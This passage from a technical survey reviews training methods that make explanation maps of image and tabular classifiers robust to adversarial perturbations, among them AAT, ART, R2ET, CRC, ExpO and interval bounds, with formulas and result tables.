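| Ordinary | 0.08 | 0.20 | 89.1 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary adversarial | 0.81 | 0.78 | 80.0 | 68.2 |
| AAT | 0.91 | 0.78 | 88.4 | 0.02 |
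| AdvAAT | 0.90 | 0.79 | 80.2 | 61.1 |

AAT produced stable maps with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but attacks on the prediction still succeeded nearly every time. Stable explanations therefore don't require robust predictions, at least by this test. The loss of clean accuracy was much larger on CIFAR-10, where AAT reached 73.7 per cent, compared with 89.9 for ordinary training and 80.3 for ordinary adversarial training.

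However, the test was weak. Ivankay and colleagues attacked the maps with only seven steps and three restarts, and used the same attack settings in training and evaluation. A longer or different search might have found larger changes, as longer searches did for GradCAM.

They also found that robustness depends on the random weights from which training starts. Across seven ways of initialising an MNIST network, the overlap for gradient maps ranged from 0.11 to 0.40 after ordinary adversarial training, though accuracy barely differed. With AAT, the overlap ranged from 0.30 to 0.39. A comparison based on a single initialisation could easily rank two methods wrongly.

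### Preferring certain kinds of map

Singh, Kumari and colleagues took a different approach in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, or ART. They trained the gradient to resemble the image. As Ivankay and colleagues restate the method, let $c_1$ be the cosine similarity between the image and the gradient of the correct class, and $c_2$ the same for the strongest competing class. The penalty is

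$$\max_{x'} \ln\big(1 + e^{\,c_2 - c_1}\big),$$

where the search varies the input at which the program computes the gradients. If the gradient resembles the same image at every nearby input, the gradients also resemble one another.

In the original ART experiments on CIFAR-10, the top-k overlap was 0.93 and the clean accuracy 89.8 per cent, better than AAT and AdvAAT on both. But when Ivankay and colleagues ran ART on MNIST, the overlap was only 0.52, no better than with ordinary adversarial training. They attribute this to the black pixels, which have the value zero and so add nothing to the similarity, whatever their gradient. Rescaling the pixels to between −1 and 1 raised the overlap only to 0.58.

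Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, point out that ART pulls the map away from the object if the object is dark or the background contains bright pixels. They replaced ART's alignment with two penalties on Integrated Gradients maps.

The first penalty favours maps that concentrate on a few pixels for the correct class and spread out for the strongest competitor. A softmax turns each map into a probability distribution over pixels. Write $p_{\text{true}}$ and $p_{\text{rival}}$ for the two distributions and $u$ for the uniform one. The penalty is

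$$\mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, p_{\text{rival}}) - \mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, p_{\text{true}}),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. This assumes that an object occupies a small part of the image, which is reasonable for a flower but less so for a texture or a landscape.

The second penalty depends on how a pixel's score changes under the perturbation. If the change has the opposite sign to the score, the penalty is the size of the change. If it has the same sign, the penalty is that size multiplied by the original score. For example, a fall of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.1 whether the score was 0.5 or 0.1, while a rise of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.05 if the score was 0.5 and 0.01 if it was 0.1. The penalty for a rise is smaller because Sarkar and colleagues consider it less harmful when a perturbation strengthens an existing attribution. They compute the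 change as $\mathrm{IG}(x,x')$ and treat it as equal to the difference between two ordinary maps, but the example with $x_1x_2$ shows that the two are not always equal.

The two penalties together gave top-k overlaps of 0.81 on MNIST, 0.82 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.77 on traffic signs and 0.70 on flowers, all above those of IG-SUM-NORM. Either penalty alone also beat IG-SUM-NORM on the three datasets where Sarkar and colleagues tested the penalties separately. The comparison is flawed, though, because they report medians, while their figures for the competing methods are identical to those that *Robust Attribution Regularization* describes as averages.

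They also compared their method with ART on a much wider residual network. On the flowers dataset, the overlap was 0.96 for their method, 0.80 for ART and 0.81 for ordinary adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training reached only 0.56 on the smaller network. The network may therefore matter as much as the choice of regulariser, although the two experiments also differed in other settings.

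### Holding on to the original explanations

If a penalty compares only the current model's maps with one another, the explanations can drift, and the model may even produce the same map for every image. Sarkar and colleagues checked for drift after training by comparing their model's maps with those of an ordinarily trained model. On flower images, the Spearman correlation was 0.90 for their method, 0.80 for RAR and 0.72 for ordinary adversarial training.

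In 2026, Hahnemann and colleagues made the comparison part of training. They fine-tune a copy of an ordinarily trained model and keep the original model's maps, $h_{\text{orig}}$, as a reference. They apply this to three forms of adversarial training. Below, $f$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, CE is the cross-entropy, $\Delta$ is the mean squared error between maps, and $x'$ is the attacked image.

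The first, X-PGD-AT, extends the standard method of Madry and colleagues. It compares the attacked image's map with the original model's map of the clean image:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'), y\big) + \lambda\,\Delta\big(h(x'), h_{\text{orig}}(x)\big) .$$

Hahnemann and colleagues note that this is equivalent to FAR. The equivalence holds for FAR's general formula, which allows an outside target, but not for AAT or AdvAAT, which compare maps from the current model.

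The second builds on TRADES, a form of adversarial training that weighs accuracy on clean images against agreement between clean and attacked predictions. X-TRADES treats the maps in the same way:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda_p\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big) \\
&\quad + \lambda_1\,\Delta\big(h(x), h_{\text{orig}}(x)\big) + \lambda_2\,\Delta\big(h(x), h(x')\big) .
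\end{aligned}$$

The $\lambda_1$ term keeps the clean map close to the original, and the $\lambda_2$ term keeps the attacked map close to the clean one.

The third builds on MART, which gives the agreement term more weight when the model assigns the correct class a low probability. With BCE for the binary cross-entropy, X-MART minimises

$$\begin{aligned}
&\mathrm{BCE}\big(f(x'), y\big) + \lambda_p\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)\,\big(1 - f(x)_y\big) \\
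&\quad + \lambda_1\,\Delta\big(h(x'), h_{\text{orig}}(x)\big) \\
&\quad + \lambda_2\,\Delta\big(h(x), h(x')\big)\,\big(1 - \Delta(h(x), h_{\text{orig}}(x))\big) .
\end{aligned}$$

The last factor of X-MART is largest where the clean map already matches the original, whereas MART concentrates on images where the prediction is poor. X-MART's weighting could still make sense, since there is little point in stabilising a map that has drifted from the original.

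The search for $x'$ also differs from the one in RAR and FAR, which looks for the largest change in the map. It depends on the attack the defender expects and may instead steer the map towards a chosen target, such as a square. The search takes 200 steps during training.

RAR's penalty is defined only for Integrated Gradients, so to test RAR on GradCAM, Hahnemann and colleagues replaced the penalty with $\Delta(h(x), h(x'))$, the same term that X-TRADES multiplies by $\lambda_2$. This version of RAR did not surpass ordinary adversarial training overall, but the result does not test RAR's original penalty.

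Tying the maps to the original model also discourages useful changes, such as the earlier shift from the grass to the dog's outline.

### Guiding the map with an annotation

Human annotations offer an alternative reference. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, combine them with adversarial training in a method called EGAT. Its loss has four parts:

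$$L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{guide}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{mix}} .$$

The first part of the training loss is the usual classification loss. The second penalises differences between the predictions for the clean and attacked images, and between their GradCAM maps. The third compares the clean map with a guide map, which marks the parts of the image that should matter. The fourth blends pairs of images from the same class and trains the model to blend their maps in the same way, with a penalty that keeps maps sparse.

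By default, EGAT uses a greyscale copy of the image as its guide map, so it needs no annotations and treats bright areas as important. This resembles ART's alignment of gradients with the image, and the same objection about dark objects and bright backgrounds applies. Chen and colleagues used human-labelled guides only in a sensitivity test. These guides raised accuracy from 46.6 to 56.8 per cent when a model trained on one photo collection was tested on another.

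EGAT searches only for perturbations that change the prediction, then penalises the change they cause in the explanation map. It therefore doesn't strictly train against the worst-case explanation, and training may never include a perturbation that distorts the map but leaves the prediction unchanged.

The experiments used ResNet-50, a far larger network than in the RAR tests, on eight photo datasets. When an attack changed each pixel by up to 0.02, EGAT classified 55.7 per cent of the LabelMe photographs correctly, compared with 7.3 per cent for the best competing method. Removing the guide map left accuracy under attack unchanged on LabelMe and raised it on five of the other seven datasets, so the guide map can't explain this gain. Chen and colleagues did not remove the map-stability term separately, so its contribution is unknown. EGAT is promising for robust predictions, but its effect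 on the robustness of explanations is largely untested, because they show the stability of the maps under attack only in example images.

### Replacing the search with a bound

All these methods train on the worst perturbation their search finds, which may not be the worst one possible. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) replaces the search with a calculation that covers every permitted input at once.

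The calculation starts with an interval for each pixel, such as 0.49 to 0.51, and carries intervals through the network. A weighted sum of intervals is another interval, and an increasing activation function maps the ends of one interval to the ends of the next. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, is harder because it multiplies quantities that are both uncertain. If one lies within $a \pm r$ and the other within $b \pm s$, their product lies within

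$$ab \pm \big(|a|s + |b|r + rs\big) .$$

At the input, this gives a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$ for every component of the gradient.

In the earlier two-neuron network with $\beta = 10$, the gradient at $a = (0.1, -0.1)$ is $(1.76, 0.24)$. If each feature may change by up to 0.05, the first component stays between 1.46 and 1.91 and the second between 0.09 and 0.54. These intervals don't overlap, so no permitted change can alter the ranking. If each feature may change by up to 0.2, the intervals widen to 0.24–2.00 and 0.00–1.76, which overlap, so they no longer guarantee the ranking.

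The method also works for ReLU networks, even though the ordinary Hessian doesn't capture their kinks. If the interval of possible inputs to a ReLU contains zero, the calculation covers every value of the ReLU's slope from 0 to 1.

Wicker and colleagues turn the limits into a penalty and train with

$$\ell(x) + \alpha \sum_i (u_i - l_i) .$$

If the penalty reaches zero, the gradient is the same for all permitted inputs, so the loss is linear there. After training, the limits on the gradient are used to check whether any gradient within them is close enough to an attacker's target. If none is, no attack can succeed.

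This guarantee holds for one test image at a time, and only for the raw input gradient of a fixed function, such as the loss or one class score. Like the earlier curvature bounds, it doesn't cover the switch to another class's gradient when the prediction changes. It also doesn't extend to GradCAM, LIME or SHAP.

The experiments covered two financial datasets and four sets of 28 by 28 pixel images: MNIST and three medical datasets. For the images, the attacker wanted the map to highlight a small square in a corner. Wicker and colleagues certified that no input image could produce such a map for a fully connected network trained on MNIST. But the corners of digit images are usually black, so they were of little use for classification, and the certificate doesn't rule out many other changes to the map. Their threshold for untargeted attacks was twice the length of the original gradient, so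 even reversing every sign in the gradient wouldn't exceed it.

Training for the guarantees reduced accuracy. On MNIST, it fell by about two percentage points for every 0.01 added to the permitted change during training. With a permitted change of 0.01, accuracy fell by 3 percentage points on chest X-rays, 5 on skin images and 20 on blood cells. The share of blood cell images certified as robust rose from 0 to 73 per cent.

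Network size is the main obstacle. Interval arithmetic ignores dependencies between quantities, so its ranges can be too wide. For example, if $x$ lies between 0 and 1, it puts $x - x$ between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. This excess width accumulates through the layers. The image networks had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and the largest had over half a million weights. Wicker and colleagues couldn't obtain useful limits for VGG-16, and their method doesn't handle pooling or batch normalisation, which many image networks use.

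### A bound for larger networks

Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, give a weaker guarantee that can be used with larger networks. They assume that the map changes linearly around the image, so a perturbation $\delta$ changes it by $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of the map's derivatives with respect to the input. If $\delta$ has length at most $\epsilon$, the change is at most $\epsilon$ times the largest factor by which $J$ can stretch a vector. For a gradient map, $J$ is the input Hessian, so this is the earlier curvature bound with the Hessian evaluated at a single point.

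Attackers usually face a limit on each pixel instead, and finding the exact maximum is then computationally intractable in general. Wang and Kong use the bound

$$\|J\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \epsilon\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} |P_{ij}|}, \qquad P = J^\top J ,$$

which follows from writing out $\|J\delta\|^2 = \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\delta_i\delta_j$ with every $|\delta_i| \le \epsilon$. It applies to input gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients. They computed it on finished models, including a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with softplus in place of ReLU, and did not train against it.

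The linearity assumption sometimes fails. On MNIST, with perturbations of length at most 0.05, 6.2 per cent of the attacked maps from AdvAAT models changed by more than the bound allowed. For IG-NORM the share was 2 per cent, and on CIFAR-10 it was below half a per cent for every model. Wang and Kong then enlarged the bound for any image where a test step in the worst direction exceeded it, and no attacked map changed by more than the new bound. The enlarged bound is a good estimate, but a test in one direction can't rule out larger changes in others. The attack in these length-limited tests targeted predictions, so it may also have missed the largest changes in the maps.

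When each CIFAR-10 pixel could change by up to 0.1, the upper bound on the rotation of Integrated Gradients maps averaged 45 degrees after standard adversarial training, 39 after AdvAAT, 36 after ART and 35 after IG-NORM. The average for TRADES, which has no explanation term, was also 36 degrees.

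## Penalties that need no attack during training

Explanation-aware adversarial training spends most of its time searching for harmful perturbations. ATEX, CRC, ExpO and R2ET skip this search. The first three compare the model's behaviour at randomly chosen nearby inputs, while R2ET uses the gradient and an estimate of the curvature at the training image. All four could therefore miss the perturbation that an attacker would pick.

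### Holding the output still at right angles to the map

In *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021) object that penalising the difference between maps directly requires second derivatives and treats the training image's current map as correct, even though it may be noisy. Their method, ATEX (adversarial training on explanations), constrains only the model's outputs.

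This penalty relies on the gradient being perpendicular to the surface of equal output. If the output stays the same whenever the input moves at right angles to some vector $\phi$, the gradient must point along $\phi$. The ideal model would locally have the form $\sigma(\phi \cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is an increasing function. A perturbation could then change the gradient's length but not its direction, as in the single-layer network discussed earlier.

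ATEX fine-tunes a copy $g$ of an already trained model $f$. One step goes as follows:

1. Compute the SmoothGrad map $\phi$ of the original model at the training image $x$.
2. Move $x$ a short distance along $\phi$ to get $x^i$.
3. Draw a random vector $u$, remove the part that lies along $\phi$, and move $x^i$ a short distance in the remaining direction to get $x^p$.
4. Train the copy so that its output at $x^p$ matches the original model's output at $x^i$.

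With $\ell$ for the loss between two outputs, the objective is

$$\ell\big(g(x), f(x)\big) + \alpha \sum_{x^i}\sum_{x^p} \ell\big(g(x^p), f(x^i)\big).$$

The first term keeps the copy's predictions close to the original ones. Despite the method's name, no step searches for a harmful perturbation.

Step 4 is the weak point, because a nearly constant output can still have a rapidly changing gradient, as in the earlier example of $0.001\sin(1000x)$. With $f(x) = x_1 + 0.001\sin(1000x_2)$ and $\phi = (1, 0)$, the penalty is almost zero, but changing $x_2$ by only 0.003 can turn the gradient by 90 degrees. An attacker who follows the gradient of the map would easily find such a direction, but ATEX has no term that measures how much the gradient changes along it.

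Tang and colleagues tested ATEX against attacks on gradient maps, but only with small softplus networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. One attack suppressed the 50 most important pixels, and the other drew the map towards a random 5-by-5-pixel square. When pixels could change by up to 0.08 on Fashion-MNIST, the top-k overlap after the first attack was 0.70 with ATEX and 0.48 for a softplus network without it. On MNIST, it was 0.81 with ATEX and 0.68 without. With the smallest perturbations on MNIST, however, ATEX did slightly worse against the second attack, at 0.70 compared with 0.73 without it. The distances in steps 2 and 3 always equalled the attack's permitted change, so the defender knew the attacker's strength in advance.

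### Comparing gradients at random neighbours

Joo, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment*, accepted the second derivatives and dropped only the search. Their penalty compares the gradient of the correct class's logit $g_y$ at the training image with the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{CE} + \mathbb{E}_\delta\Big[\;&\lambda_{\cos}\,\tfrac12\Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla g_y(x+\delta),\, \nabla g_y(x)\big)\Big) \\
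&+ \lambda_2\,\big\|\nabla g_y(x+\delta) - \nabla g_y(x)\big\|\;\Big].
\end{aligned}$$

They call the cosine term the cosine robust criterion, or CRC, and the abbreviation has since come to stand for the whole method.

If the L2 term is used alone, training can lower it just by scaling down the output, which doesn't make the rescaled heat map any steadier. For example, multiplying the output of the sharp two-neuron network by 0.1 brings its gradients at $a$ and $b$ closer together than those of the smooth network, though its gradients still point 75 degrees apart. Such scaling doesn't affect the cosine term.

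The cosine term alone has a different problem because it does not constrain the gradient's length. Joo and colleagues point out that the gradient could keep its direction near a training image while shrinking towards zero at the edge of the sampled region, then reverse just beyond it. They also found that a very large $\lambda_{\cos}$ produced maps that highlighted edges regardless of what the image showed. These maps were highly stable but gave little information about the prediction. Adding the L2 term makes training steadier because it limits changes in both the gradient's length and its direction.

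In each training step, the program draws one $\delta$ per image, with every entry uniform between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. It computes both gradients, adds the penalty to the loss and updates the weights. Joo and colleagues treated the gradient at the clean image as a constant during the update, which sped up training by about 25 per cent without noticeably affecting the results. Comparing the two gradients also works with ReLU networks, as do the finite differences in CURE.

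They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with about 1,300 training images per class. All the networks used softplus. The results below are for gradient maps. "Similarity" is the average cosine similarity between maps before and after random noise. The insertion score is the average probability of the correct class as pixels are restored to a blank image, from the highest-scored to the lowest. The last column gives the insertion score when the pixel order comes from an attacked map.

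| Dataset and penalty | Accuracy (%) | Similarity | Insertion, clean map | Insertion, attacked map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 94.0 | 0.724 | 40.8 | 31.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Hessian | 93.3 | 0.864 | 46.6 | 38.3 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 only | 93.3 | 0.908 | 49.3 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 and cosine | 93.0 | 0.931 | 53.4 | 48.9 |
| ImageNet-100, none | 79.0 | 0.790 | 39.8 | 29.8 |
| ImageNet-100, Hessian | 78.9 | 0.830 | 42.4 | 33.6 |
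| ImageNet-100, L2 only | 78.0 | 0.913 | 44.2 | 35.4 |
| ImageNet-100, L2 and cosine | 78.0 | 0.942 | 45.2 | 37.0 |

The combined penalty gave the best maps by all three measures, and accuracy fell by only one percentage point. However, the similarity score favours the method, because training minimises the same change under uniform random noise that the test measures, and Joo and colleagues chose the penalty weights that gave the highest score.

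The attacked maps are stronger evidence, because a 100-step search had steered them towards a picture frame. On CIFAR-10, the attack lowered the insertion score by 9.1 points without a penalty and by 4.5 with the combined penalty. On ImageNet-100, it lowered the score by 10.0 points without a penalty and still by 8.2 with the combined one, so most of the improvement in the last column for ImageNet-100 comes from better clean maps. The attack was also mild, changing pixels by at most 2 brightness steps out of 255, a quarter of the usual limit.

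On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, Joo and colleagues compared their method with ATEX and ART. The similarity was 0.76 without a penalty, 0.77 with ATEX, 0.84 with ART and 0.90 with their combined penalty. ATEX's gains on MNIST hardly carried over to these colour photographs, at least under random noise.

The random draw is the part of the method most likely to fail against a worst-case search. For small perturbations of a smooth model, the L2 term behaves much like the Hessian penalty estimated with random vectors, which depends on all directions. Suppose that, of the 3,072 eigenvalues of a CIFAR-10 model's Hessian, one is 10 and the others are 0.5. A random step of length $r$ typically changes the gradient by about $0.53r$, whereas a worst-case step changes it by $10r$. Flattening the sharp direction to 0.5 would cut the worst-case change to a twentieth but the typical change only to $0.50r$,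 so the penalty does little to encourage it. Joo and colleagues state that they don't consider the worst case and aim for "probable robustness". Neither CRC nor ATEX withstood the stronger search by Hahnemann and colleagues in 2026.

### Widening the gaps between features

A small change in the gradient can reorder features with nearly equal scores. In *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, Chen and colleagues therefore propose R2ET (robust ranking explanation via thickness), which tries to keep the top features' scores well above the rest.

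Let $G_{ij}(x) = h_i(x) - h_j(x)$ be the gap between the scores of features $i$ and $j$, where $i$ ranks above $j$. The pair's explanation thickness is its average gap on straight paths from $x$ to nearby inputs $x'$:

$$\Theta_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{x'} \int_0^1 G_{ij}\big(x + t(x'-x)\big)\,dt .$$

Top-k thickness averages this over every pair with $i$ among the $k$ highest-scored features and $j$ outside them. Because thickness is an average, it can be positive even when two features have swapped order by the end of a path. For example, if the gap falls steadily from 1.5 to −0.5, the average is still 0.5.

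Computing thickness directly would take many gradients. With 10 neighbours, 10 points on each path and two backward passes per point, each training image would need 200 backward passes. The surrogate avoids this by assuming that the gap changes linearly. If $H_i$ is row $i$ of the input Hessian and $\delta = x' - x$, then

$$G_{ij}(x + t\delta) \approx G_{ij}(x) + t\,(H_i - H_j)\cdot\delta .$$

The average of $t$ along the path is ½, and a perturbation of length at most $\epsilon$ can make the last product no lower than $-\epsilon\|H_i - H_j\|$. This gives

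$$\Theta_{ij} \;\gtrsim\; G_{ij}(x) - \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\,\|H_i(x) - H_j(x)\| .$$

Thickness grows if the gap widens or the curvature falls, so R2ET minimises

$$\mathrm{CE} - \lambda_1 \sum_{i \le k < j} G_{ij}(x) + \lambda_2 \|H(x)\| ,$$

with the features numbered from the highest score to the lowest.

Chen and colleagues state the limit on $\Theta_{ij}$ as a strict bound, but it can fail when the gap doesn't change linearly. In the two-neuron network with $\beta = 10$, the gap at $a$ is 1.52, and the formula puts the thickness on the path to $b$ at 0.68 or more. The true value is 0, because the gap falls symmetrically from 1.52 to −1.52. A strict bound would need the largest nearby value of $\|H_i - H_j\|$, and finding it would require the search that the penalty avoids.

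In each training step, the program protects the ranking from the previous iteration and computes the gradient at $x$. With $n$ features in total, it multiplies the score of each of the top $k$ features by $n-k$ and every other score by $-k$. The products add up to the sum of all the gaps between top features and the rest, so the program doesn't have to go through the pairs. It then estimates the Hessian's norm from the difference between two gradients. A variant called R2ET-mm compares only pairs close to the cut-off, such as the features ranked just above and just below it.

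"For free" here means without an attack. Chen and colleagues count three backward passes per update for R2ET, instead of the usual one, and 40 search steps for RAR. R2ET also requires tuning $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ and choosing between the variants.

Chen and colleagues also claim that R2ET is equivalent to a form of adversarial training:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\delta_{ij}} \Big[\mathrm{CE} - \sum_{i \le k < j} G_{ij}(x + \delta_{ij})\Big].$$

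This attacker may use a different perturbation for each pair of features, subject to a joint limit, whereas a real one must use a single perturbation for the whole image. The equivalence also can't be exact in general, because R2ET's loss depends only on the gradient and Hessian at $x$, while the min–max problem depends on gradients at other inputs. For example, a kink just beside $x$ would change the min–max problem without changing R2ET's loss.

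A guarantee in the same paper is sounder. No feature pair can change places if the perturbation's length is at most

$$\min_{i,j} \frac{G_{ij}(x)}{\max_{x'}\|H_i(x') - H_j(x')\|} .$$

At $a$, this gives 0.108 for the sharp two-neuron network and 0.141 for the smooth one, even though the gap is 1.52 in the first and only 0.20 in the second. Wide gaps are of little use if the curvature grows with them. R2ET subtracts a curvature penalty instead of dividing by the curvature because training on a similar ratio hardly converged, according to *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*. Another theorem by Chen and colleagues is less helpful because it only gives a maximum number of steps for an attack algorithm to finish. Wider gaps tend to raise this maximum, but that doesn't mean the attack will take longer.

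Their experiments covered eight datasets. The main attack pushed the scores of the top features below those of the other features without changing the prediction. The table gives the percentage top-k overlap after this attack for three tabular datasets, two image datasets and ADHD, a dataset of brain networks.

| Training | Adult | Bank | COMPAS | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ADHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
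| Ordinary | 87.6 | 83.0 | 84.2 | 59.0 | 66.5 | 45.5 |
| Softplus | 97.4 | 95.4 | 99.5 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 42.5 |
| Hessian penalty | 87.1 | 78.4 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 58.2 |
| Fast adversarial | 68.4 | 80.0 | 84.2 | 56.0 | 61.6 | 59.4 |
| R2ET, gaps only | 97.5 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 82.8 | 67.3 | 60.7 |
| R2ET | 92.1 | 80.4 | 92.0 | 85.7 | 75.0 | 71.6 |
| R2ET-mm | 87.8 | 75.1 | 82.1 | 85.3 | 78.0 | 58.8 |

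Softplus alone beat the full R2ET on all the tabular datasets, and on Bank the full R2ET did worse than ordinary training. These datasets have only 16 to 28 features and $k$ was 8, so even unrelated rankings would overlap by 29 to 50 per cent. On the image datasets, the full R2ET did about as well as the Hessian penalty alone. The gap term clearly helped on ADHD, raising the overlap by 13 percentage points. Chen and colleagues suggest using the gap term alone when there are few features and the full loss when there are many, but they drew this rule from the same results.

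The comparison with adversarial training is weak. Chen and colleagues used a "fast" version with a single search step to keep training times similar. It searched for inputs that narrowed the gaps, but then trained the model only to classify them correctly, with no penalty on the attribution map. The table therefore can't show that R2ET matches RAR or AdvAAT.

Chen and colleagues' best evidence for thickness comes from an R2ET model trained on COMPAS. The number of attack steps before the first top feature dropped out correlated at 0.89 with an input's thickness and at only 0.06 with its Hessian norm. This result comes from a single model, trained to maximise thickness, on a dataset with 16 features.

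In *Robust Ranking Explanations*, an earlier version of the work, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023) also checked faithfulness by removing the highest-scored features until the prediction changed. On MNIST, this took 18 per cent of the features with R2ET and 37 per cent with ordinary training, so R2ET's top features mattered more to the prediction. On COMPAS, R2ET required removing more features than ordinary training, 27 per cent against 17. The team also fine-tuned already trained models for at most 10 epochs with the gap term alone. The overlap reached 100 per cent on Adult and Bank and 98 per cent on COMPAS, so even a short retraining may be enough on small tabular datasets.

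### Making the model easier to fit with a line

ATEX, CRC and R2ET all start from input gradients. LIME fits a linear model to the original model's outputs instead of computing gradients, and its explanation is only as good as that fit. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Perer and colleagues, 2019) introduces explanation-based optimisation (ExpO), which trains the original model to be easier to fit.

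In each training step, the fidelity version draws $m$ random inputs $x'_j$ around the training example and computes the model's outputs. It fits a linear model with coefficients $\beta$ by least squares, then adds the average squared error of the fit to the training loss:

$$R(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(f(x'_j) - \beta\cdot x'_j\big)^2 .$$

The program differentiates through the fit as well as the outputs, but it needs no input gradient.

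This also penalises curvature. If $f$ is quadratic near $x$, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the fit includes a constant term, then with many samples the fitted linear model matches the slope of $f$ at $x$. The remaining squared error averages $\frac12\sigma^4\|H\|_F^2$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $f$ at $x$. A linear $f$ therefore incurs no penalty, however steep it is, whereas the gradient penalty of Ross and Doshi-Velez would penalise its slope.

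The number of samples must exceed the number of features, because otherwise the linear fit passes through every point and the penalty is zero. A CIFAR-10 image would need more than 3,072 samples, and the computation needed for the fit grows with the cube of the number of features. A version that needs less computation perturbs one randomly chosen feature at a time and fits a line along it.

ExpO suits LIME because both use the model's outputs over a region around the input. If one linear model fits that region well, a small change to the input gives an overlapping region and nearly the same fit. The fine ripple in the model's output that defeats ATEX's penalty would hardly change a LIME explanation, though it could still greatly change a gradient map.

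Plumb and colleagues tested networks on seven regression datasets and on a hospital dataset for predicting whether patients die. They explained the models with LIME and with MAPLE, a related method that learns its neighbourhoods from the data. Their penalty reduced the error of LIME's fit by at least about a quarter on every dataset, and often by more than half, with little change in accuracy. It also made LIME's explanations steadier under random noise. On the hospital data, the average squared change in the explanation fell from 0.026 to 0.005, while accuracy was 83.4 per cent, compared with 83.0 without the penalty. Ordinary penalties on the size of the weights made no significant difference to LIME or MAPLE. By contrast, weight decay did stabilise LIME in the retraining study by Meyer and colleagues, which changed the model instead of the input.

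The tests did not include SHAP. In a workshop paper with the same title, Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2019) explain that SHAP's linear models act on features that are either present or absent, which was too restrictive for their purpose. They also derive a bound on how much worse the fit can be on new data than on the training data. The bound applies to the average fit, so a few inputs can still have very poor explanations, and an attacker needs only one of them near the original input.

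No experiment searched for adversarial inputs. The stability tests used random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and Plumb and colleagues state that ExpO does not address adversarial attacks on explanations.

For images, where a linear model of individual pixels means little, they offer a stability version:

$$R(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(f(x'_j) - f(x)\big)^2 .$$

Despite its name, ExpO-Stability penalises changes in the model's output and never computes an explanation. For small noise, the penalty averages about $\sigma^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in each pixel, so it shrinks the gradient without directly limiting the curvature of $f$. On MNIST, the average squared change in the gradient map fell from 6.94 to 0.0008 with accuracy unchanged at 99 per cent. Gradients about 93 times shorter would produce the same drop even if their directions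 were no more stable. Plumb and colleagues found the new maps visibly clearer, but a measure that ignores gradient length, such as cosine similarity, would be needed to show whether the directions also became more stable.

Plumb and colleagues also tested whether better LIME explanations help people. Participants had to raise a model's predicted house price by a set amount, changing one unnamed feature at a time and using LIME's scores as a guide. The researchers excluded a few people who seemed to be clicking at random. The remaining 54 needed 8.0 changes on average with the ExpO model and 11.5 with an ordinary one. Of these, 28 found the ExpO model's explanations more useful, 11 chose the ordinary model's and 15 had no preference. Some who preferred the ordinary model said it let them reach the goal faster. Plumb and colleagues attributed this to luck, because that model's predicted price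 could jump unexpectedly into the target range.

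## Ordinary adversarial training compared with specialised defences

The methods in the last two sections all add something to training to make explanations more robust, whereas ordinary adversarial training only teaches the model to classify perturbed images correctly. Hahnemann and colleagues tested both kinds of method in 2026, and the ordinary ones did better in most comparisons.

### The comparison

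The experiments used three ResNet20 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, each with a clean accuracy of at least 91.57 per cent, and fine-tuned copies of them with nine defences. Three defences were forms of ordinary adversarial training: PGD-AT (the standard method of Madry and colleagues), TRADES and MART. Four penalised changes in GradCAM maps: X-PGD-AT, X-TRADES, X-MART and the GradCAM version of RAR. The last two, ATEX and CRC, train without a worst-case search.

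Every attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The attacker knew the defended model's weights, and the researchers retuned the attack for each model in 100 trials. Without retuning, a defence can look strong because the attack was tuned for a different model. The researchers trained a separate explanation-aware model for each attack goal, so each of these models was tested on the attack it had been trained to resist. Noppel notes that for ATEX, CRC and the ordinary methods, the researchers tested the same models against every goal.

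The table gives fooling rates for attacks that use a square as the target, and vulnerability (the average distance between clean and attacked maps) for attacks without a target. Lower is better for both. The clean accuracy ranges cover the models trained for these four attacks.

| Defence | Prediction-preserving: fooling rate (%) | Prediction-preserving: vulnerability | Dual: fooling rate (%) | Dual: vulnerability | Clean accuracy (%) |
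|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 0.329 | 99.8 | 0.337 | 91.9 |
| PGD-AT | 0.3 | 0.021 | 0.1 | 0.023 | 76.1 |
| TRADES | 0.3 | 0.023 | 0.0 | 0.029 | 79.8 |
| MART | 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.1 | 0.021 | 74.6 |
| X-PGD-AT | 99.9 | 0.303 | 0.5 | 0.042 | 71.0–77.8 |
| X-TRADES | 0.2 | 0.037 | 0.0 | 0.018 | 81.4–88.1 |
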